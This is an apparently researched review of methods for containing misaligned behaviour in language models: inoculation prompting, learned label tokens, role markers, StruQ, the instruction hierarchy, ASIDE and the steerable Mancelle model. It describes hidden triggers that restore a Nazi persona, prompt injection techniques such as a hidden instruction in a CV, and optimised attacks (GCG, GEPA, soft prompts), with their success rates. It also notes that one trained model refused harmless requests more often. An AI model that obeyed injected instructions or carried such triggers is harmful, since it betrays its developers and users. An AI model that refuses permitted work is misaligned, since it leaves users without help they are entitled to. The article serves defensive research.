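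In a second experiment, about 3% of the training examples led the model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler whenever a request had a particular format. The label was a general instruction about role-play. Without inoculation, the models gave his name as their own in 31% of tests with that format. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. When the label was restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Some prompts that shared a few words with the label also brought the persona back, as did some that asked for the opposite. Broader misalignment changed less. Its rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the label was restored.

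The rates varied widely between training runs. A different label worked much better, suppressing the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to that label restored it. Prompts that restore the persona resemble triggers for an unintentional backdoor, and developers can't easily search for them in advance because a prompt's meaning is a poor predictor of its effect.

Even without inoculation, a model can learn misaligned behavior that appears mainly under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 90% of the data. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% with a system prompt that resembled a coding task.

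### The case for using it anyway

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses inoculation in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning on production tasks. Africa and Holmes write that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

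Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why inoculation might work better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself under the label, so the label already accounts for them. Anthropic's models also reason before answering, and the reasoning may explain why the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. Cheating on a task may also be less strongly associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona.

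They tested the first two ideas by fine-tuning models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to other questions when the exact label from training was used again.

| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, answering directly | 18.4% |
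| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model that reasoned first, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped it from misbehaving under prompts that merely resembled the label. This training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not a Qwen model. Reasoning seems to help, but most of the improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1 came before the training data included the reasoning text, so something else about those answers must matter.

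Anthropic's figure is consistent with these findings, because it describes behaviour without the label, which inoculation improved in both sets of experiments. A large reduction in default misbehaviour is worth having, and Dubiński and colleagues agree that the method may be beneficial if developers know its limits. But a developer who tests only without the label will miss the misbehaviour that remains when the label is present.

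### Teaching a new token its meaning before fine-tuning

An English label shares its words with ordinary prompts, so one possible remedy is a label with no ordinary meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried a neologism, a new token added to the model's vocabulary. A new token starts out meaningless, and Tan and colleagues had found that meaningless labels don't inoculate, so O'Brien's team taught the model the token's meaning in midtraining, before any chat training.

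1. They generated documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special training mode named by the token, and behave well outside it. In one, an assistant dismisses the warning signs of a heart attack, and a researcher's note explains that it would normally tell the user to seek urgent help.
2. They trained Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with 300 million tokens of its earlier pretraining data.
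3. They taught the model to chat with 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the token.
4. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.
5. They tested it with a normal system prompt.

In some versions, the dangerous advice was also written in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English. The style represented something useful that the model should keep, and the model kept it to varying degrees.

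The main comparison model was fine-tuned with the same system prompts but had no special midtraining, and its tokenizer split the token's name into existing tokens. It gave dangerous advice in 49% of tests and misbehaved in 41% of tests on other subjects, compared with 21% and 17% for the model with midtraining. A model trained with plain inoculation prompting, using 64 paraphrases of an English label and no special midtraining, gave dangerous advice less often than the midtrained model and misbehaved about as often on other subjects.

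The token's meaning explains only part of the improvement. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents in which the mode was unrelated to harm, such as a mode where the assistant relates every question to baking. Across three such topics, midtraining reduced misbehaviour by 9 points on dangerous advice and 13 on other subjects, compared with about 32 and 20 points for the documents about unsafe behaviour.

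In reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, the new token worked better than plain inoculation prompting. With documents covering all three chosen kinds of unsafe behaviour, every run showed close to zero misbehaviour under the normal prompt, while plain inoculation failed in at least one run. Plain inoculation did better when the reward also included following precise formatting instructions. The models with midtraining had learned to associate misbehaviour partly with those instructions, which ordinary users also write.

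The method was also hard to tune. It worked best with 300 million tokens of documents and less well with 1.8 billion, and the recipe did not transfer reliably to models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters.

The new token didn't prevent conditional misalignment either. When a system prompt described the token's mode with an ordinary English word of similar meaning, dangerous advice rose from 21% to as much as 51%, and misbehaviour on other subjects from 17% to 37%. The comparison model without midtraining did about as badly. The same prompts had no such effect before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice.

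### A label that users cannot type

Africa, a co-author of both the O'Brien and Tan papers, worked with Holmes on a different way to learn the token. They freeze the model and train only the new token's entries in the model's vocabulary, two lists of numbers that take up about 20 kilobytes. The training data is about a thousand pairs of answers. Each pair answers the same request, once with the unwanted trait and once without. The model has to name the trait with the new token, say whether an answer shows the trait, or choose which of two answers shows more of it.

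They then fine-tune the model on the bad examples, with the token as the whole system prompt, mixed with an equal number of good examples without the token. Before release, they delete the token's entries, so the software can no longer turn any typed text into that token.

The experiments used three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. On the main tasks, where the test could distinguish the methods, models inoculated with the English label gave misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time when that label was in the prompt. Models inoculated with the learned token did so at most 8% of the time with the same English label in the prompt. For sports and financial advice, none of the 21 typed prompts tried, including translations, malicious personas and imitations of the token, raised the danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some prompts brought the trait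 back in medical advice and artistic taste.

A new token is not enough without this training. When Africa and Holmes gave a token the same starting values as an ordinary word and skipped the word training, typing that word restored the trait in two models. Part of the trait can also attach to the English around the token. This may help explain O'Brien and colleagues' leaks, because their system prompts placed the token inside ordinary sentences.

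Africa and Holmes also gave an attacker the model's weights and used GCG, the automated search that Sam and colleagues had run against harm tags, to find system prompts that would restore the trait. The search failed on Qwen. On OLMo it restored the trait about half as much as it did after inoculation with an English label, and on Gemma nearly as much. The trait is still in the network, and it returns if someone puts the token's entries back. Another method, gradient routing, sends the learning from bad examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. It usually leaked less, but it could also remove useful behaviour. In the sports test on Gemma, where the useful trait was adding historical background, 13% of answers still included that background after gradient routing, compared with 89% after inoculation with the learned token.

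The learned token failed on two of Wichers and colleagues' tasks. With it, the Qwen model agreed with a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time by default, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with an English label. On the harassment task, models trained with the learned token were more abusive than those trained with the English label when a prompt asked for abuse. Making a label impossible to type can't help if the model already shows the trait without the label.

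### Training stages

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in a fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning run that the developer would do anyway, so it doesn't remove a stage. O'Brien and colleagues' version adds a training stage, for a total of four: pretraining, midtraining, chat training and the final run on mixed data. Africa and Holmes train their token on a frozen model, so by the definition used here, that run is part of preparing the label.

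Inoculation might still save a corrective stage after training on bad data, but none of these studies compared the two approaches directly. Dubiński and colleagues tested a corrective stage without inoculation by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under standard questions and fell to 0.41% under a system prompt that resembled a coding task, compared with the 31% they found in inoculated GPT-4.1 models. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the models and prompts differed, but they give a developer little reason to drop the corrective stage.

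## Reserved tokens that separate instructions from data

Africa and Holmes made their label impossible to type by deleting its entries before release. Most chat systems also have labels that users can't type, but the software keeps adding them to the text. These control tokens mark the source of each piece of text, such as the developer, the user or a web page. A model that can tell these sources apart might follow the developer's instructions and treat the web page only as something to read.

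### One formatted conversation

People used to get answers from base models by writing prompts like a script, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), developers later replaced these names with reserved tokens that software inserts. Usually, a system marker introduces the developer's instructions, a user marker introduces the user's messages, and a tool marker introduces anything a program has fetched, such as search results.

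Mistral's *Control Tokens*, a page in the French company's guide for developers, has a short example. The model receives it as one continuous sequence:

| Order | What the model receives | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A token that opens the whole text | Software |
| 2 | A token that opens the user's message | Software |
| 3 | "Hello, how are you?" | User |
| 4 | A token that closes the user's message | Software |
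| 5 | "Fine, and you?" | Model |
| 6 | A token that ends the reply | Model |

The network reads each token as a number. Software converts the user's words into the numbers of ordinary tokens, then adds the markers' numbers around them. A user who types a marker's printed name gets only the ordinary tokens that spell it. In the first version of Mistral's tokeniser, the markers were ordinary text, so users could type them and break the format. All later versions use reserved tokens.

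Mistral gives two other reasons for the change. A reserved marker takes one token, instead of the three or so needed when it was written as text. Reserved tokens also reduce errors at boundaries, where the tokeniser may split text into sequences the model never saw in training.

Like Lee and colleagues' token, and unlike a magic token, a role marker doesn't have to be secret.

### Prompt injection

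Programs often combine a developer's instruction with text from someone else. In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in that text, and the model follows it as if it came from the developer or the user. For example, if a company uses a model to score CVs, an applicant might hide an instruction in their CV to give it full marks.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Prompt injection targets the application developer's instructions instead of the model provider's safety rules. The injected request can look harmless, such as a request to print the number 10, which a filter for dangerous content is not designed to catch.

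Early telephone networks had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could imitate the signals. Engineers eventually fixed this by separating the two, and Chen and colleagues want language models to separate instructions from data in the same way.

Role markers stop an attacker from forging the label, but the instruction and the CV still reach the network in one stream. The model has to learn from examples to treat text after one marker differently from text after another.

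### What models learn from the markers

Ye and colleagues trained probes to read a text's role from a model's internal activations. They put the same passages of web text inside each of five kinds of role marker, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. In all four models tested, the probes still identified the messages as user text, with average probabilities between 76% and 88%. The average probability of tool text was at most 20%.

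Models do register the markers, since otherwise the probes couldn't have learned anything from identical passages. But when the marker and the style of the text disagree, the style matters more. This probably results from ordinary chat training, where text inside user markers nearly always looks like something a user would write, so a model can learn to recognise the role from either cue. In Si and colleagues' training data, by contrast, only the magic token indicated the mode.

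The probes also showed that text registers less strongly as system text the further it is from the start of the input, and adding more system markers didn't prevent this. This may explain why long system prompts tend to lose their authority.

Role confusion also predicts whether an attack will work. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent (a model that can take actions with tools), attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected request scored lowest on the probes' measure of similarity to user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

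### StruQ

Chen and colleagues combine three measures.

1. Reserved tokens separate the instruction, the data and the response. Each new token starts with the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network) of the word or symbol it replaces, because fine-tuning was not enough for the model to learn a token from scratch.
2. A filter removes anything in the data that matches a marker. It repeats this until nothing more matches, because a deletion can join the remaining text into a new match.
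3. Fine-tuning teaches a base model to follow only the instruction part.

Half of the fine-tuning examples are unchanged. In the other half, if an example includes data, software adds an instruction from another training example to that data. In about half of these cases, it also inserts a fake reply before the added instruction. The correct answer always ignores the addition. For example, if the instruction is to summarise a paragraph about bees, and the paragraph ends with a request to name three rivers, the training answer summarises only the part about bees.

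Both instructions come from the same collection, so their wording doesn't reveal which one to follow. But the added instruction always comes second, so the model could learn to follow the first instruction without relying much on the markers. Earlier work cited by Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to separate roles can teach them such shortcuts.

The tests used 208 requests with an injected instruction to print a particular word. The first row below gives the success rate of the most effective hand-written attack in each column.

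| Attack | Llama 7B, ordinary | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Optimised by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised with access to the weights (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written attacks but fewer of the optimised ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because optimised attacks adapt to each task, while the attacks in the training data don't. Optimised attacks need over 100 times as much computation as hand-written ones, and one of them, GCG, also requires the model's weights, so some attackers couldn't use them.

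The reserved tokens may contribute little to this protection. With the filter and the special fine-tuning, the best attacks that imitated the markers succeeded 1% of the time, whether the markers were reserved tokens or ordinary text. Delimiters without special training reduced the success rate of one strong hand-written attack only from 96% to 85%.

StruQ suits programs that can send the instruction and the data separately, but it isn't designed for open-ended chat or for stopping jailbreaks.

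### A second test of StruQ

The StruQ tests mostly used one injected request. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used many, drawn from two benchmarks. One covers seven language tasks, such as spotting spam, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. The paper also tested SecAlign, which an overlapping team developed after StruQ and which uses DPO to train the model to prefer answers to the real instruction.

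The scores show how well each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed the attacker's task, from 0 to 1, on the first and second benchmark.

| Defence | Hand-written attack | Optimised attack | Optimised attack tailored to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 and 0.46 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 and 0.14 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

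StruQ again worked well against the hand-written attack but gave no protection against an optimised attack designed for it. The optimised attacks were run on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other, so the scores are rough.

Jia and colleagues also found that StruQ lowered the model's scores on legitimate tasks, from 0.65 to 0.54 and from 0.45 to 0.35, a drop that did not show up in the original tests. Some of the drop may come from fine-tuning a finished chat model again, since the original StruQ models started from base models.

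### The instruction hierarchy

A StruQ model ignores every instruction in the data, but a chat model has to follow some of its user's instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes ranking instructions by source: system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, then tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car-sales assistant, the model should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

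OpenAI researchers created two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they used a language model to split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different ranks, and the model being trained learned to write the whole poem. For conflicting instructions, it generally learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't continue. They treated any instruction in a web page as conflicting.

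They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples with SFT and RLHF, and compared the result with a model trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. Training on the examples improved resistance to system message extraction by 63%. Only describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training.

Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had internalised the hierarchy. But they put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a habit of deferring to higher-ranked text can't explain the improvement. The model may instead have become more likely to refuse prompts with certain kinds of wording. It also refused harmless requests more often when they looked like attacks.

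Wallace and colleagues expected their model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI next used the method in GPT-4o mini, which was vulnerable to a simple, hand-written attack. The attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on Jia and colleagues' two benchmarks, and the model scored 0.71 and 0.73 on legitimate tasks, so the model performed the attacker's tasks about as well as its own. A test like this is fair to the hierarchy only if the developer's task and the untrusted text are in separate messages, as Wallace and colleagues recommend.

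### The hierarchy since 2024

OpenAI's published rules for its models now include the ranking. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority. Users can override some defaults, for example by asking the model to make fun of them, but they can't override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's newer training data. The current order of priority for instructions is system, developer, user, tool. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning and generated new attacks during training. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks, including attacks by human testers, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests, so it wasn't simply refusing more. Still, an average failure rate of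 about 6% gives an attacker who can try repeatedly many chances to succeed.

More levels of authority make the problem harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with two levels, but GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests conflicts among many levels. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. These models had probably never trained on so many levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a five-level method and reports that no earlier published method handled more than three or four levels.

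### ASIDE: a label on every token

A role marker comes at the edge of a passage, so the model has to keep track of it through everything that follows. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead put the label in every token. When a token is part of the data, the software rotates its embedding by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and changes each pair by the rule

(a, b) → (−b, a)

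For instance, a token with the embedding (0.3, 0.8, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (−0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5) when it appears in the data. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers. The rotation preserves the embeddings' lengths and the angles between them, so words in the data keep their relations to one another. But each rotated embedding is at right angles to the original, which gives the network a clear way to tell data from instructions from the start. The method adds no trainable parameters, and an attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing any particular text.

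Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on 51,800 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. The comparison models used reserved markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. In the main test, an unrelated instruction appears in either the instruction part or the data, and models score high if they follow it only when it is in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points, generally with little change in usefulness.

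It also reduced the average success rate of attacks hidden in the data.

| Test set | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, first set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, second set | 45.0% | 36.0% |

The improvement varied widely between models. On the second set of StruQ attacks, nearly all of it came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models had an average attack success rate of about 50% with markers and 49% with ASIDE. Against attacks typed directly by users, ASIDE lowered the success rate by about nine points on two test sets and made little or no difference on two others.

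One experiment gives good evidence that the rotation itself helps. When the team gave the injected text unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed the injection almost twice as often.

Probes could distinguish instructions from data perfectly in ASIDE's first layers, and better than in the comparison models in later layers. More than a quarter of the StruQ attacks still worked. Clearer information about roles evidently helps, but a model can still follow an instruction labeled as data. This may be partly because the fine-tuning data contained no examples of instructions the model should ignore.

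These test sets contain fixed attacks, so they don't measure how ASIDE would perform against optimised ones. The experiments also cover only single exchanges in which the software can already identify which text is data. An email program can do this, but a chatbot often can't, because a user may paste an article and a question into the same message. The rotated tokens still share one stream with the instructions, whereas Castillo and colleagues send their labels through a separate encoder.

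### What each method adds to training

| Method | Training stages | What changes | Attacks in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 2 | Fine-tuning examples and a filter | Yes |
| Instruction hierarchy | At least 3 | Examples for SFT and RLHF | Yes |
| IH-Challenge | At least 3 | Reinforcement learning on an existing chat model | Yes |
| ASIDE | 2 | Embeddings of data tokens | No |

StruQ and ASIDE fit into the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that a developer would do anyway. The instruction hierarchy adds examples to both SFT and RLHF, and needs another model to write attacks. IH-Challenge requires an extra training run after the model's usual training.

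None of these methods replaces preference training, because they teach a model which instructions to follow but not which of several acceptable answers people would prefer. StruQ and ASIDE have only two stages because both stop after supervised fine-tuning. A developer could combine them by rotating the data tokens, as ASIDE does, and training on StruQ's examples in the same run.

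## Labels in a separate input channel: Mancelle

Unlike StruQ and ASIDE, Mancelle-3B has a separate input for its labels. Castillo and colleagues published this 3-billion-parameter language model in November 2026. Its encoder reads the labels, and its decoder reads and writes text. Every decoder layer also receives the encoder's output, but nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so a user can't forge a label.

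The labels are also unusual in that they describe what the next passage is about, change every few sentences, and are extracted by software from another language model.

### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activations into parts, many of which people can interpret. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes the standard form, which approximates each activation as a sum:

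activation ≈ b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a feature direction, a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learned. Each f is the strength of that feature at the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once, so only a few features out of a very large number are active at any token.

In an invented example with b = 0, a "loans" feature has the direction (1, 0, 2) and a "cattle" feature has the direction (0, 3, 1). An activation of (0.5, 6, 3) is then 0.5 times the "loans" direction plus 2 times the "cattle" direction, which suggests that the text is mostly about cattle and slightly about loans.

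Castillo and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, built for Google's Gemma 3 4B model. They labelled 53.8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages that Fan and colleagues had used.

1. Software cuts each document into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. Gemma reads each segment on its own, so the label can't include anything from earlier in the document.
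3. For every feature, software records the highest activation anywhere in the segment.
4. It discards unsuitable features and merges similar ones into units.

The last step was necessary because over a thousand features were active in an average segment. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, reviewed a description and examples of each feature and rejected the inconsistent ones. The researchers checked 150 features by hand and agreed with the model on about 80% of them. They then grouped the 16,261 features that passed by similarity of description and chose the groups that best covered the corpus with no more than 100 groups active per segment. This left 844 units containing 7,208 features. Half of the units combine five features or fewer, but the largest combines 176, so some are probably rather vague.

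The encoder sees only some of the active units. For each segment, software picks a random number of the most active units, usually around a dozen, and marks them as present. It also picks some inactive units and marks them as absent. The label for a page about beekeeping might list insects and farming as present and banking as absent. Because the numbers vary, the model learns to work with short labels as well as long ones.

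### Splicing documents together

Training does little to teach a model to use a label that repeats what the preceding text implies. If a page has discussed beekeeping for 500 words, the next segment will probably be about beekeeping too.

Castillo and colleagues made the text less predictable by cutting documents at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffling what came after the cuts. A page about beekeeping might continue with the history of railways. Only the label indicates the change, so the model has to use it. At these cuts, the label also marks as absent the units that would have been most active in the original continuation, such as the unit for insects.

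The benefit of reading a label is the information it adds to the preceding text:

information from label = H(next segment | text so far) − H(next segment | text so far, label)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Castillo and colleagues prove that a decoder which ignores the labels can't reduce its loss below the first term, while one that uses them can get down to the second. Splicing increases the gap by raising the first term.

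An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that there are 100 equally common topics, and that an unspliced document stays on its topic in the next segment 95% of the time and otherwise moves to any other topic with equal probability. A label naming the next topic then gives the model about 0.6 bits of information. With 15% of boundaries spliced, the document stays on topic only about 81% of the time, and the label gives about 2.0 bits, about three times as much.

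Splicing helped modestly. Smaller models trained with it showed 12.2% stronger steering at the maximum setting than those trained without it, with no change in fluency. Splicing made little difference to how well the models resisted attacks.

### The model's own labels

Someone has to supply a label for every segment, including when the operator has no preference. The decoder therefore has two outputs. One predicts the next token, as usual, and the other predicts which units will be active in the next segment. The training loss combines them:

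loss = next-token loss + 0.1 × feature-prediction loss

When nobody steers the model, software takes the units that the decoder predicts most and least strongly for the next segment and sends them to the encoder as that segment's label. The decoder then writes the segment and predicts the units for the one after it, and the process repeats.

These predicted labels can't give the decoder any information that wasn't already in the text. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that labelled training doesn't reduce the model's loss when it generates text but does produce a decoder that an operator can steer with labels.

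By default, then, the mixture formula still applies, and a hostile passage could change the label without access to the encoder. Castillo and colleagues list this as a possible weakness but expect that an attacker would need access to the model's internals. I think that is optimistic, because the feature-prediction output is meant to follow the text, so ordinary hostile text might well be enough. They also tested attacks only while the model was being steered.

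### Teaching the model to chat in a chosen direction

After pretraining, Mancelle-3B goes through supervised fine-tuning on 1.25 million conversations, with shorter segments of about two sentences each. In 29% of the conversations, the assistant's reply has an unrelated theme. To make these replies, the team gave GPT-4.1-mini an instruction and a concept, such as a financial term, and asked it to answer the instruction through that concept. The reply had to include the concept from the first sentence without ever naming it, and the concept could not change a factual answer. A check for contradictions removed about 12% of the replies.

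The team chose GPT-4.1-mini over the newer GPT-5.6-luna after a pilot. Both models' replies sounded themed, but the theme affected the content more in GPT-4.1-mini's, which produced more distinctive labels.

Software computes the labels for these conversations from the replies, as in pretraining. The themes are random and can't be predicted from the user's question, so the team switched off the feature-prediction loss for the first segment of each themed reply to avoid training the model on noise.

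### Setting a label

Castillo and colleagues tested two main ways for an operator to choose a direction. In the first, which they call Conditioning, software collects example replies, half expressing a concept and half not, and subtracts one group's average label from the other's. The second requires only a one-sentence description of the concept, which a small trained network turns into a label.

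A strength setting then blends the operator's chosen label with the label the model predicts. At 0 the model uses only its own label, and at 6 only the operator's. Nearly all the steering happens above strength 3. A language model graded how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. With Conditioning, the average grade was 0.27 with no steering, 0.37 at strength 3, 1.00 at strength 5 and 1.31 at strength 6.

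In one sample, Mancelle-3B was asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and steered by a description of loans and mortgages. It wrote that the cost is "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". It also wrote that the beef typically comes from Argentina, but it made a similar mistake with almost no steering, so the label didn't cause the error. Steering doesn't always work, even at full strength. The label for rental services had no obvious effect on a reply about drawers for clothes.

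### Steering without an attacker

The tests use AxBench, a benchmark that pairs concepts with unrelated instructions. The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for following the instruction, expressing the concept and reading well. Its concept score matched a human rater's 60% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 54% of the time.

The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. The team fine-tuned it on Mancelle's ordinary conversations, then made two further versions by also training it on the themed conversations. One receives the concept as an instruction in the prompt, and the other receives a SteerLM-style list of Mancelle's units with a level for each. The team also prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two open chat models trained on over 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for Mancelle-3B.

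| Model and steering method | Concept | Following the instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, Conditioning | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt only | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, trained with concept prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, trained with SteerLM-style lists | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
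| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

The strongest steering came from an ordinary model with an ordinary prompt, after training on the right conversations. Castillo and colleagues point out that this version had an advantage because its prompts had the same form in training and testing. Mancelle trained on labels computed from finished replies, but in the tests its labels came from other examples or from a description. That is a fair point about the experiment, but a developer could have the same advantage in practice.

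Conditioning's small lead over prompting Qwen and SmolLM3 is within the noise. Both of those models wrote more fluently, as expected with so much more training.

### Prompts that try to remove the concept

Each attack adds a suffix to the user's instruction and is meant to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. Castillo and colleagues ran the attacks on 50 concepts.

They first used GEPA, an automated search in which a language model proposes suffixes and keeps those that lower the concept score. The search starts from a polite request to avoid the concept and makes up to eight proposals. A typical result is an instruction to answer in plain language and leave out code, technical terms and anything else related to the concept.

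For each concept, they also trained an attacker, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote 64-token suffixes. They trained it with reinforcement learning for 40 steps, with 16 suffixes per step. They counted a concept as steered if its score was at least 1 and the text was reasonably fluent. They counted it as broken if the attack then lowered the score by at least 0.5 without ruining fluency.

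| Model and steering method | Concept score before and after GEPA | Share kept | Concepts broken by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, Conditioning | 1.33 → 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, description | 1.16 → 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, trained with concept prompts | 1.66 → 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, trained with SteerLM-style lists | 1.26 → 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 |
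| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.24 → 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.22 → 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 |

Unsteered replies score nearly 0.3, so GEPA removed essentially all of the steering from the two prompted chat models. Their fluency improved slightly.

This is a weak test of prompting as a safeguard, though. The steering instruction and the attack were both in the user's message, and the attack came later. A model that follows the later request is arguably doing what the user wants. A developer who cared about control would put the instruction in the system message and use a model trained to prioritize system messages, as in the instruction hierarchy.

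The two further Pythia versions are stronger baselines. Against GEPA, the version trained with concept prompts kept a slightly smaller share of its score than Mancelle but still scored higher, at 1.41 against 1.23. The trained attacker reversed this ranking by lowering that version's average score from 1.65 to 1.14, while Mancelle's fell only from 1.38 to 1.33 with Conditioning and from 1.18 to 1.16 with a description. Neither Pythia version had StruQ-style training in ignoring contrary instructions, so a developer could probably make the prompt-based method more robust than it was here.

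Mancelle may also resist these suffixes partly because it isn't very good at following instructions. Castillo and colleagues give that explanation for the similar robustness of their smaller models. It can't fully explain Mancelle's robustness at the larger size, since Pythia's base model is not obviously stronger than Mancelle and its steering broke much more often.

Mancelle ran at strength 6 in all of these attacks. Castillo and colleagues write that a suffix could affect the label, because the software recomputes the labels for every attacked prompt. But elsewhere they describe the labels at strength 6 as fixed by the chosen concept. If so, the suffix could influence only how the decoder used the label, and the tests provide little evidence about settings where the model's own prediction still affects the labels.

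### Attacks with access to the weights

An attacker who has the weights can use a soft prompt, which replaces typed tokens with lists of numbers that an optimiser adjusts directly. Such a prompt can do things that no real text can. Castillo and colleagues added four soft tokens to each instruction. In one version the numbers could take any value, and in the other each soft token had to be a weighted mixture of real tokens.

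| Model and steering method | Unrestricted soft prompt | Share kept | Mixtures of real tokens | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, Conditioning | 1.30 → 1.06 | 81% | 1.36 → 1.24 | 91% |
| Mancelle-3B, description | 1.21 → 0.97 | 81% | 1.16 → 1.07 | 92% |
| Pythia, trained with concept prompts | 1.66 → 0.56 | 33% | 1.68 → 0.56 | 33% |
| Pythia, trained with SteerLM-style lists | 1.23 → 0.44 | 36% | 1.22 → 0.51 | 42% |
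| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.25 → 0.56 | 45% | 1.25 → 0.63 | 51% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.22 → 0.41 | 34% | 1.21 → 0.61 | 50% |

This is the clearest result in Mancelle's favour. The version of Pythia that steered most strongly before the attack lost two thirds of its score, and both of Mancelle's methods scored well above every alternative after the attack. Running the unrestricted attack on Mancelle for four times as long didn't lower its score any further.

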